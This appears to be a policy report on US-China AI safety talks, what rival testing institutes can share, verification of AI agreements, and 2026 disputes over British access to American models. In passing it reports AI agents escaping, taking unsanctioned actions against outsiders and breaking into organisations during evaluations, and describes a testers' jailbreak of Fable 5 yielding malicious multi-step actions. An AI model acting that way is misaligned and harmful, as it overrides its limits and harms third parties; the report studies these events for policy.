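### Where the institutes fit in

The terms the two governments have published assign no task to CAISI or any Chinese institute. Bessent's department has led for the United States, and the AI talks have taken place alongside negotiations on tariffs and farm goods. CAISI's staff may well have briefed him, since few others in the government could explain how to test a model before release, but nobody has said so publicly.

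CAISI would be the natural American partner for an exchange of methods. The Chinese partner is harder to guess, because separate bodies represent China abroad, test models and approve products for sale. Beijing could send a mixed delegation, and its composition would reveal a lot about whether Beijing wants to compare tests or mainly to talk.

The incident channel doesn't seem to work yet. On 10 November, seven weeks after the Washington summit, Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish. Neither government has publicly named the office that would answer a call, and there is no sign that anyone has used or rehearsed the channel. An unannounced arrangement could exist, but a completely secret channel would be of little use for AI incidents because companies and testers would need to know whom to inform.

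### Whether scientists' statements influence governments

People who organise unofficial dialogues hope that officials will eventually adopt what scientists propose. The incident channel is a good test case because the idea appeared in a scientists' statement two years before it appeared in an official text.

In Venice in September 2024, the scientists asked every state to set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents. These authorities would prepare a joint plan for serious emergencies. Five months later, CnAISDA's founding document called for early warning thresholds. Yao and Xue Lan belong to CnAISDA, and both have signed statements from the dialogues. In April 2025, the Politburo's study session called for risk warning and emergency response. The Washington agreement followed in September 2026.

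The sequence of events is consistent with the hoped-for influence, and the same people appear at more than one stage. The evidence is weakest for the last step, from Chinese policy to an agreement, because the agreement also needed Trump's approval. He has shown little interest in recommendations from scientists' dialogues, and the American official who pushed for the channel was his treasury secretary.

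Both governments had other reasons to agree. Leaders have used hotlines to manage dangerous rivalries since the Cold War, and at the same summit the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communication (CBS News). The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 had just shown what an AI incident could look like. By November, Trump was under pressure over a growing number of technology outages at home (WGCU).

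The July incident can't fully explain the talks, though. On 24 July a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China was willing to carry out the "important consensus" the two leaders had already reached on AI, presumably at their Beijing summit in May, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026). AI was therefore on the agenda before the incident, which may have made a channel more urgent without being the reason for the talks.

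The resemblance between the two texts is only weak evidence of influence. Suppose a government that had listened to the Venice scientists would have a 60% chance of setting up an incident channel, and a government that had never heard of them would have a 40% chance, because hotlines are an obvious idea. Someone who at first thought influence as likely as not should then raise their estimate only from 50% to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 60%. These numbers are invented, but any plausible ones give a small change.

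Adoption of a more unusual proposal would be better evidence that governments had listened to the scientists. The Venice scientists also recommended tripwires, which are agreed warning signs that trigger a response. If governments that had listened to them adopted tripwires 20% of the time and others only 1%, finding tripwires in an official text would raise the estimated probability that a government had listened from 50% to about 95%. The two governments adopted the part of the proposal for which they least needed scientists' advice, and the published terms of the September agreement contain no tripwires, model registration or joint emergency plan.

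Similar wording can also mislead about who influenced whom. Xi's phrase about keeping AI under human control resembles the title of the scientists' 2025 statement from Shanghai, but the Chinese government had already used it in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, before the first dialogue published anything. The phrase goes back at least to ethical norms issued in 2021 by a Chinese expert committee that Xue Lan chaired. Experts may well have shaped the official language, but as advisers at home, years before they signed statements with foreigners.

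Unofficial talks probably have more influence on military AI. The Brookings Institution and a Tsinghua centre associated with Fu Ying have held a separate dialogue on AI and security since 2019, with former officials among the participants. The participants discussed human control over nuclear weapons before the American and Chinese presidents affirmed it in 2024. But the American government had already stated the same policy by itself in 2022, so the talks may have done more to convince Beijing that the subject was safe to discuss than to supply the idea.

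Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods is the part of the official talks closest to the work of the scientists and institutes. Participants in the 2025 Shanghai dialogue had called for safety authorities to coordinate and for common ways of evaluating models. The plan is as likely to have come from CAISI's daily work as from that request. Either way, it makes sense only because people on both sides already know how to test a model, so the institutes' existence may have influenced the agenda more than the statements they signed.

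### Reputation and intelligence gathering

Some critics think such talks mainly help China look responsible. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist, said after Shenzhen that Beijing's goal had been to "keep dragging things out and keep talking" (*As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*, 2026). According to the same article, Trump had little to show for three summits in one year. CnAISDA's record gives this view some support, since it held international events before it had any staff.

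Chinese observers are also suspicious of American motives. The economist Cui Fan thinks the United States wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological lead, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Trump and Bessent have said much the same. A new American rule that further restricted China's access to advanced chips took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting.

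A government can seek a good reputation and still do something useful. CnAISDA's founding text gave Chinese researchers official cover to discuss catastrophic risk in public, whatever its sponsors intended. Public promises, such as the Seoul commitments, also give outsiders something to check. The concern about reputation is a good reason to judge a dialogue by what the participants do in the following year, but not to stay away, because attending takes only a few days of a scientist's time.

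Intelligence gathering is a more serious concern. A visiting researcher can learn which AI abilities the other side worries about, who its best people are and what its testers find difficult. The danger seems small in the scientists' dialogues, because professors mostly discuss published work and have no access to secret tests or the parameters of closed models. Some of this learning is also the purpose of the meetings. For example, an American official who finds out that Chinese scientists fear losing control of AI has gained intelligence that probably makes both countries safer.

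This reply is less convincing for official talks about testing. If CAISI explained how it checks whether a model can help with a biological weapon, it might also reveal what its tests would miss. CAISI and its Chinese counterparts would have to decide which methods they can show a rival, and the official talks have not yet reached that level of detail.

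## What theory says rivals can safely share

Researchers have tried to work out which technical knowledge rival states could share without making each other's AI more dangerous. Their papers rest mostly on judgement, because rival institutes have shared too little for anyone to measure the effects. Officials deciding what to show a foreign tester can still use the papers as a checklist of what could go wrong.

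### Four risks and four areas of work

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of its permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. An accidental Soviet detonation could have started a war, so the United States benefited too. The early devices were also simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites this case to show that a leader can benefit from helping a rival, then examines the risks of doing the same in AI safety.

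Joint work on AI safety between rivals could carry four risks. It might advance AI for everyone, since some safety techniques also make models more capable. It might help the rival catch up. It might reveal secrets about something other than AI. For example, two countries that jointly study how AI could attack digital infrastructure may have to describe their own infrastructure. It might also give one side a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

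The paper rates four areas of research against these risks:

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Reveals other secrets | Gives an opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
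| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification means checking an existing claim. If a developer says it trained a model on a certain dataset, verification confirms or refutes that, whereas an evaluator would try to find out what the data were without starting from a claim. The two sides can agree beforehand which claims to check, which limits what the inspectors learn. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, whose members let one another fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Designing verification hardware together is riskier, because the two sides may have to discuss how their chips work, and one of them could build in a hidden flaw that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems in the open and paying people to find the flaws.

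Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as safety frameworks, a common definition of an AI incident, or rules for protecting a model's parameters from theft. They get the lowest ratings because they mostly record what all parties already know.

Infrastructure includes the computers and software that researchers use for safety work. A shared computing cluster is risky because a partner could use it to build a harmful system.

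Evaluations are difficult to share because good testers need techniques for getting the best possible performance out of a model, and those techniques are also useful to developers. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" improves its results in many tests, and some developers have put the instruction into their products. Tests for weapons-related capabilities also draw on specialist knowledge that governments keep secret.

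### Where the ranking is weak

Protocols rank as safest largely because they transfer the least. The paper deliberately leaves out the benefits of cooperation, so it can't show whether cooperating in a safe area is worth the effort. Two rivals who write down what both already know run little risk but may also gain little. A common definition of an AI incident is an exception: it reveals almost nothing, but Washington and Beijing need one for their planned incident channel.

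The low rating for verification applies only to research on the methods, not to their use. Two universities can study an inspection device without seeing anyone's data centre. But before the device can be used, a government has to let it, and perhaps a rival's inspectors, into the building. The paper notes that the inspectors might also learn about the security systems there.

The risks also vary more within the areas than between them. Among evaluations, a test of whether a model spreads false information in Swahili contains almost nothing that a hostile state could use, unlike a test of knowledge about nerve agents. UK AISI's Inspect counts as infrastructure, but Bucknall and colleagues think it probably reveals no sensitive information, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory has used it without having to negotiate. Applying the four questions to each item would therefore be better than relying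 on its area's rating. The paper does say that governments should not avoid cooperating on infrastructure and evaluations altogether.

Protocols may also be harder to agree on than the table suggests, because states often use international standards to favour their own companies. The paper cites telecommunications standards that Chinese companies promoted and benefited from, though it adds that such misuse is the exception. CAISI has been instructed to secure American dominance of international standards, which raises the same concern about the United States.

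None of the 22 authors lists a Chinese affiliation, so the ratings mainly reflect what a Western government would fear. Given what CAISI has published about Chinese models, a Chinese official might give joint evaluations a higher risk rating than the one in the table.

### What to share with friendly institutes

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) covers the easier case of sharing within the Network, whose members are mostly allies. Thurnherr first asks whether sharing a piece of information would build trust, strengthen the other institutes or help the members agree. If it would, she asks whether the information belongs to a company, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security.

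Thurnherr would share low-risk information by default, including standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, incident definitions and lessons on how to run an institute. She would have institutes decide case by case whether to share detailed test methods, forecasts and unfinished research. The most sensitive group includes access to unreleased models, proprietary information such as model parameters, and reports of cyber incidents at AI companies. She would keep these from the Network, though an institute might share them with a close ally. Test results also belong in this group before a model's release, because they could help the developer's competitors, but afterwards an institute can consider sharing them.

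One reason for her caution is that every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Suppose each institute has a 2% chance of leaking a document, independently of the others. The risk is 2% if Britain shares the document with one ally, but about 17% (1 − 0.98⁹) if it shares it with all nine other members of the Network. The 2% is invented, and nobody has published a real figure.

The institutes have broadly followed this pattern. They have published software and common guidance, but the Network as a whole has no access to unreleased models. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) also advised against such access, noting that the Network, unlike the British and American governments, has no means of pressuring companies.

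Besides secrecy, another reason to limit sharing is the danger of a research "monoculture", which Thurnherr mentions but does not work into her framework. If every institute uses the same test, they all miss the same things. This is a concern for the Network because much of its common method comes from three institutes.

Thurnherr's proposal and the analysis by Bucknall and colleagues both identify standards, incident definitions and testing software as good places to start. But Thurnherr is an author of both papers, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they had been written independently.

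### One biological weapons test at five levels of disclosure

Suppose an institute has built a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. It can disclose the test to a foreign partner in stages:

| What the institute discloses | What a partner gains | What a hostile state could gain | Thurnherr's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| General method | Can build a similar test and judge whether the institute's conclusions are sound | Learns which dangers the institute looks for and which it may overlook | Share by default |
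| Scores | Can warn its ministers about a model without testing it | Learns which models are worth stealing or jailbreaking | Case by case after release; at most close allies before it |
| Questions and answers | Can repeat the test, find mistakes and try it on other models | Gets expert knowledge, and a yardstick for building a model with this ability | Case by case |
| Ways of drawing out the ability | Can find out what a model does at its best | Can use the same techniques to misuse a model or improve its own | Case by case |
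| Access to the model | Can check the result for itself | Could misuse the model or tamper with it and, if it gets the parameters, copy it | At most close allies |

The general method might be for experts to write questions about laboratory work, mark the model's answers and compare them with answers from people who have only the internet. This is close to what institutes already publish. An overall score also reveals fairly little, especially if the model is already on the market. A breakdown by topic is more sensitive because it shows which parts of the work the model can help with.

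Sharing the questions also creates a risk that they will leak and developers will train on them, which would make the test worthless. Bucknall and colleagues mention early experiments with secure environments that keep test data private during use. A partner might then be able to run the test without reading the questions, but it could not notice a badly written one or easily find out why its score differed from another institute's.

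The hardest decision is whether to share techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, since keeping them secret is dangerous too. Suppose human experts score 55% on a test. An institute gets a model to score 70% with its best techniques, while a partner that does not know them gets 40%. The partner would conclude that the model is worse than an expert and might allow it onto the market.

These numbers are made up, but the problem could arise between the United States and China. MacCarthy and Schonander's *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026) cites an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests about biological weapons less reliably than American models did. Americans would therefore be safer if Chinese testers were good at finding such weaknesses. But the same techniques might help Chinese developers build stronger models, and neither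 Thurnherr nor Bucknall and colleagues offer a way to weigh the two effects against each other.

The order of the levels changes for an open-weight model. Any institute can already test the model without asking, so granting access reveals nothing new. Sharing questions and techniques becomes more dangerous, because anyone can immediately apply them to the model. A first exchange between CAISI and a Chinese institute could reasonably be limited to general methods and overall scores for released models. That would let the two institutes see whether they look for the same dangers, but not check each other's results.

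### Proving a promise without revealing secrets

Instead of teaching a rival how to test models, a government could prove that it has kept a specific promise. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve American, Chinese and European researchers, examines this possibility. The Safe AI Forum published it on 24 November 2026, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The paper starts with how to turn the aims of AI governance into concrete claims that someone can check, such as "No training run in this data centre used more than 10²⁶ operations last month", since an aim like "AI must remain under human control" is too vague.

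They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Other work on verification gives an idea of what each might involve.

Oversight depends on people, such as inspectors, auditors and employees who report violations. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protection among its mechanisms and warns that developers' own reports do not replace outside checks. Because inspectors usually need permission to enter, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods of detecting secret data centres and training runs by whether they need the suspected country's approval, special rules for advanced chips, or little or no access.

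According to Lawfare, cryptography allows one side to run an agreed program on its secret data and show the other side the result, with evidence that it used the right program and data. In principle, a developer could prove that its model had passed a test without handing over the model.

Infrastructure-based verification uses equipment in the data centre. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes devices that record the traffic between computers. The operator commits to the records, so that it cannot change them afterwards, and a program in an isolated environment checks a random sample. If a share *f* of the records shows a violation and the program checks *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one is

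1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If one record in a thousand shows a violation, a sample of 3,000 will include at least one violation about 95% of the time, even if there are billions of records. But the sample can't reveal anything about a data centre the inspectors don't know about. The proposal keeps cryptographic proofs as a fallback until they mature.

Shih and colleagues say that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research, testing, and talks with officials and industry. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* gives a somewhat more optimistic assessment of one combination, special hardware in data centres plus a shared data centre that both sides have verified. It predicts severe political obstacles to checking AI in mobile devices such as weapons. If that is right, the understanding on human control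 of military decisions that Bessent described after Shenzhen would be among the hardest promises to verify.

Shih and colleagues also draw lessons from past cooperation. The usual precedents in this field are nuclear. American and Soviet scientists worked together on verification in the Joint Verification Experiment, which helped advance arms control negotiations. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that, with enough preparation, AI would be no harder to verify than nuclear weapons were. The preparation would include developing secure ways to inspect chips and building a first, incomplete system that governments could extend quickly once they had the political will.

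Political will can also disappear. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) attributes this mainly to Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's nuclear build-up, and better instruments would not have removed either cause.

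Technical institutes could still do much of the preparation. They could draft the claims, build the devices, test whether they can be cheated and eventually run agreed tests in a shared data centre. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress recommended that countries with national AI institutes build technical capacity for verification together, and that the United States use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) draws on the history of nuclear verification and advises starting the technical work even if an agreement seems unlikely. It also proposes an exchange between verification experts.

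The Chinese institutes' ties to the state need not disqualify them from this work. *Local detours on a narrow path* points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Chinese nuclear sites alongside two Chinese bodies that belong to Party-led ministries. The outside inspectors make up for the Chinese bodies' lack of independence, so competence and openness matter more than independence. AI has no international inspectorate, so for now a foreign partner would have to rely on a Chinese institute's word.

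### Whether Chinese institutes should join the Network

Before the Network's first meeting in 2024, Adan, Guest and Araujo proposed three tiers of membership. Core members would vote and have access to everything the Network shares. Associate members would join working groups and see selected material but not vote. Observers would contribute to particular projects, and could be universities, companies or individuals.

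One argument for making China a full member is that the United States and China build the world's most powerful models, so a common method is worth less if one of them has no say in it and may ignore it. But core members need a well-resourced institute and strong cybersecurity. CnAISDA had no staff of its own when researchers last studied it, and CAISI seems very unlikely to agree to give it a vote.

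Associate membership would allow cooperation on shared interests without giving China full access. Britain did something similar at Bletchley Park, where Chinese officials attended only some of the meetings. CnAISDA was created after associate membership was proposed, and it is now the obvious Chinese candidate. But some of its members build models, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Adan, Guest and Araujo wanted to keep companies in the observer tier to protect the Network's independence, and by the same reasoning the laboratory should be an observer at most.

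Single institutes or scientists could be given observer status for the length of a project, so that failed cooperation would end with the project. The 2024 proposal suggests the Shanghai laboratory, which built the widely used evaluation platform OpenCompass, as well as CAICT, Tsinghua's governance institute and individuals such as Andrew Yao. The Carnegie Endowment gives two aims for American engagement with China: making systems safer in both countries and learning more about each other's safety practices. Observers would mainly help with the second, since they could not make commitments for any Chinese developer or ministry.

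The case for keeping China out became stronger in September 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy the abilities of American models by collecting their output, a practice called distillation. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation groundless. If it is true, CAISI has good reason not to discuss ways of drawing out a model's abilities in front of a Chinese institute. Other members might also say less if a Chinese delegate were listening.

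China can learn from the Network without joining it, because the Network's members publish so much of their work. For example, *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, by Dong (2026) of Tsinghua University, opens with UK AISI's finding of 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents, which the institute had published only days before.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would have the allies start and bring in others later. He imagines the Network growing into an international AI agency that certifies countries' regulation, with certified countries getting access to advanced chips. This would give China a reason to join, though under rules that others had written. It would have less reason to join if it learned to make enough good chips itself.

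Observer status for a limited project seems the best of these options. If a rival attends, the chance of its learning a secret rises from 17% to 100%, so members could discuss only what they would be willing to publish. The Network's joint tests already use mostly public benchmarks and open-weight models, so this would restrict them less than it might seem. Members can keep sensitive work in their bilateral agreements, as they do now. The Mandarin part of a joint test would be a natural project, since Australia had to analyse the Mandarin results in 2025.

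### What nobody has tested

All these proposals assume that institutes can separate knowledge that makes AI safer from knowledge that makes it more powerful. Thurnherr admits that the boundary is unclear. Nobody has checked whether material an institute considered harmless later helped a foreign developer, and finding out would be difficult.

Plans for deeper exchanges also assume that an institute can deliver what it promises. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the analyst Poe Zhao explains that Chinese regulators can inspect a public AI service's training data and algorithms, but the rules give no independent evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory. New Chinese guidance lists models that deceive evaluators or break out of test environments as risks, but it is not binding. American institutes depend on voluntary agreements.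 In both countries, an exchange that required access to unreleased models would need the consent of companies, which hardly feature in the theory.

Verification proposals such as Belfield's rely on advanced models needing huge, visible data centres for training. He acknowledges that his scheme would be less convincing if developers could spread training over many sites or get the same results with much less computing power.

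The theory explains what a state can safely share better than it explains why a state would share it. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue in the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) that the two countries can cooperate without trusting each other, because both want to contain AI-driven cyber incidents before they spread through shared software. But they note that whoever reports a failure bears the burden and may expose a weakness to attackers, while everyone else benefits. Information that is safe to share in theory can therefore stay secret because its owner gains nothing by releasing it.

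Many people hope that easy cooperation will lead to harder cooperation. Thurnherr expects trust from practical work to make more advanced projects possible. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the September agreements between Trump and Xi have no means of verification and treats them as confidence-building measures, like those of the Cold War. Such measures may lead to more, but the two governments could also stop at the easy part and present it as progress. CAISI and a Chinese institute could test this cheaply by running the same public benchmark on the same open-weight model and trying to explain any difference in their scores. This would require them to exchange code and logs, and both governments would have to decide whether even that was too much to share.

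## What happened when cooperation came under strain

The United States has restricted joint work with both a rival and an ally. In March 2025 it added the Beijing Academy of AI to an export control list. In 2026 it twice limited access to American models in ways that affected UK AISI, its closest partner in testing. The British dispute is better documented publicly, but several of the most repeated claims about it come only from unnamed officials.

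### The June suspension

In spring 2026, UK AISI's access to American models seemed secure. In April, it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directing agencies to design a voluntary framework in which developers give the US government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before any other "trusted partner". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. The order rules out compulsory licensing of new models. It does not mention allied governments, so it left open when UK AISI would get access.

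Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's cyber defence programme. UK AISI had tested both before release, as a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). On release day Xander Davies, who leads the institute's attacks on safeguards, announced that his team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. Within hours the team had obtained malicious answers to single questions. After two more days it could sometimes get the model to take several malicious steps in a row, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

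Anthropic received an export control directive from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic, from using either model. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive gave no details of the security concern.

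The British jailbreak probably did not prompt the directive, though some observers wondered whether it had. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. But the British finding could have had the same effect. An institute that reports a weakness cannot control how the developer's government reacts, and that reaction may end the institute's own access.

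Keir Starmer's government spent the following weekend asking the White House to restore British access. An unnamed source told reporters there was "zero chance" of an exemption (The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*). In the Lords on 16 June, the minister said only that Britain was in touch with the US government and that she would not discuss US export decisions.

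The Commerce Department let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them. By then Anthropic had tested the Amazon technique on other models and found that all of them, including much weaker ones and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outsiders can check it because most of the models are on the market. The company also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time.

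Anthropic adds that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the Commerce Department had restricted a model whose safeguards its own testers rated highly. It is unclear whether anyone consulted CAISI before the directive went out.

British access to Mythos 5 recovered quickly. UK AISI was running the model in its cyber tests by late July, when some of its agents attacked outsiders. The British and American institutes also published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 that month, so the dispute does not seem to have damaged their technical work.

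The US government's U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos damaged confidence in the supply of American AI systems. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and said it undercut global safety. In a letter of 3 August, five members of the US Senate (2026) complained that the administration and Anthropic had settled the matter out of public view, and warned that allies might doubt whether American systems would be available when needed. They asked what standards governed such decisions and what steps would protect allied users.

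### A model British testers did not get

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and did not give it to UK AISI. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, confirmed this by letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and trade, writing that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model" (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The Financial Times had reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute until after launch (The Next Web, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*).

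De Zoete and the Cabinet Office both stressed that other access continued. UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shortly before its public release (ITPro, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). De Zoete added that the institute's relationships let it test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps" (Mint, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). That is only partly reassuring, because Anthropic presented Mythos 5.1 as its most advanced model for biology and cybersecurity, two of the institute's main subjects.

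Nobody has explained on the record why Anthropic left UK AISI out. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which retells the Financial Times report, says some British officials suspected that the US administration had asked Anthropic to do so, but had no confirmation. Anthropic said at the launch that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to widen access at home and abroad. This suggests that the government had some say in who got the model, but does not establish that it ordered the exclusion. Anthropic gave the older Mythos 5 to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, at about the same time, so it had not stopped working with foreign public bodies.

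Another possible reason, which no official has mentioned, is an accident at UK AISI. In August the institute had disclosed that Mythos 5 agents took 17 unsanctioned actions against outsiders during its tests, and a developer might reasonably hesitate to lend it a stronger model before it had improved its controls. But Anthropic's models had also broken into real organisations during other evaluations, so Anthropic could hardly single out the British institute, and OpenAI lent the institute Astra weeks after the accident.

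Parliament also had trouble getting answers from the institute. In a letter of 7 September, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to a meeting request and had then proposed a date when members were away. He did not mention Mythos 5.1, but such delays make it hard for the committee to find out which models the institute can test.

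### The White House request and the reversal

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. An unnamed senior official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and that this was its policy for "every new frontier model" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The next day an unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Business Standard).

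The request very probably existed, since there is one source for it in each government, though the British government's statement neither confirmed nor denied it. Its exact terms are unknown because neither government has published it. It may have covered two or three models or all future ones, and it is unclear whether the companies felt free to refuse.

The senior official's claim about a standing policy does not fit the earlier record very well, because UK AISI had tested Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Astra before their public release. The claim could still be true if American agencies had tested each of them first. Outsiders cannot check this because the administration has not published its framework for AI security (Semafor, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, 2026).

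On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had restored British access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* and Butcher's (2026) *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* repeated the account. Butcher also wrote that a White House order had led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1, which officials had only suspected in September. Nobody has said when the White House made the request, which became public more than three weeks after the model came out.

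Narayan said on the record the next day, 12 October, that UK AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". Argon, the only model he named, is made by Google. The reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his example does not show that those two companies had resumed sharing. According to The Indian Express, ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Narayan was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the newest models, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

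| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The United States barred foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from 12 to 30 June | Anthropic's statements and the senators' letter |
| The White House refused Britain an exemption in June | Unnamed source |
| UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release | The institute's director, in a letter to Parliament |
| The US government was behind that decision | Suspicion of unnamed officials in September; stated as fact in October press reports |
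| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American agencies test first | One unnamed official in each government |
| The White House withdrew the request | The Telegraph's report |
| UK AISI was testing new models by 12 October | The minister, who named only Gemini 4 Argon |

### Security, protection or bargaining

The official explanation, that the United States wanted to secure its own systems first, is plausible. A model that finds unknown flaws in software is most dangerous before anyone has repaired them, and each additional user makes a leak more likely. UK AISI works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Even a friendly intelligence agency might prefer to keep a newly discovered flaw secret. A short head start for American defenders would reduce these risks.

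This explanation also fits who got Mythos 5.1. The executive order lets the government see a model before other trusted partners do, but by 1 September Anthropic was already sharing Mythos 5.1 with American organisations while Britain was still waiting. The government's preview alone cannot explain that difference, but it would be explained by a wish to repair American companies' systems before foreigners got the model.

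The explanation is weaker for models already on sale. Anthropic and OpenAI launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, and ITPro reported that the request covered new models from both companies. If it included these three, British testers had to wait for models that customers could already use. UK AISI, unlike ordinary customers, can have safeguards switched off, so there was still something to protect, but much less than with Mythos 5.1.

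British officials quoted by the Financial Times feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. The US government wants to shield its AI industry from foreign rules, and CAISI's mandate includes resisting them. In the week of the Politico report, Prime Minister Andy Burnham was in New York proposing that UK AISI take a leading role in global AI regulation, and Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". The Trump administration distrusts foreign regulators, so it might not want to supply evidence to UK AISI, which advises them.

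Protecting the industry may explain why Washington cared little about British objections, but it is a weak explanation for the restrictions themselves. Keeping a model from testers does not help a company sell it, and UK AISI cannot regulate anyone. The June directive also took two American products off the market. The senators thought such interventions pushed customers towards Chinese models, and noted that the share price of one Chinese laboratory on the US export control list roughly doubled after the suspension.

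The United States could also have used access as a bargaining chip. It had done something similar in December 2025, when it suspended its technology agreement with Britain to win trade concessions. The quick reversal after a minister's lobbying looks like the end of a negotiation. However, there are no reports of an American demand linked to the models or of a British concession in October. The reversal came 17 days after the Politico report, and an American review might also take about that long.

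Security is probably the main reason, given the wording of the executive order and the preference for American organisations. The bargaining explanation has the least evidence behind it, but the motives can coexist, and a security review that began for good reasons can become useful in a trade negotiation. If American agencies regularly release models to UK AISI after a fixed period, that will support the official explanation, whereas a wait that changes with the state of trade talks will support the bargaining explanation.

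### Depending on permission

UK AISI can get access to an American model only if the developer agrees and the US government allows it. The institute's agreements with companies cover only the developer's consent, so they could not have helped in June, when Anthropic had no choice. Its memorandum with its American counterpart does not promise access to any model.

The institute's strengths did not protect it either. It was able to find weaknesses in Fable 5 within hours, had published findings that embarrassed developers, and reported to ministers who could call the White House. Those political connections helped in October, according to The Telegraph, but the same kind of appeal failed in June.

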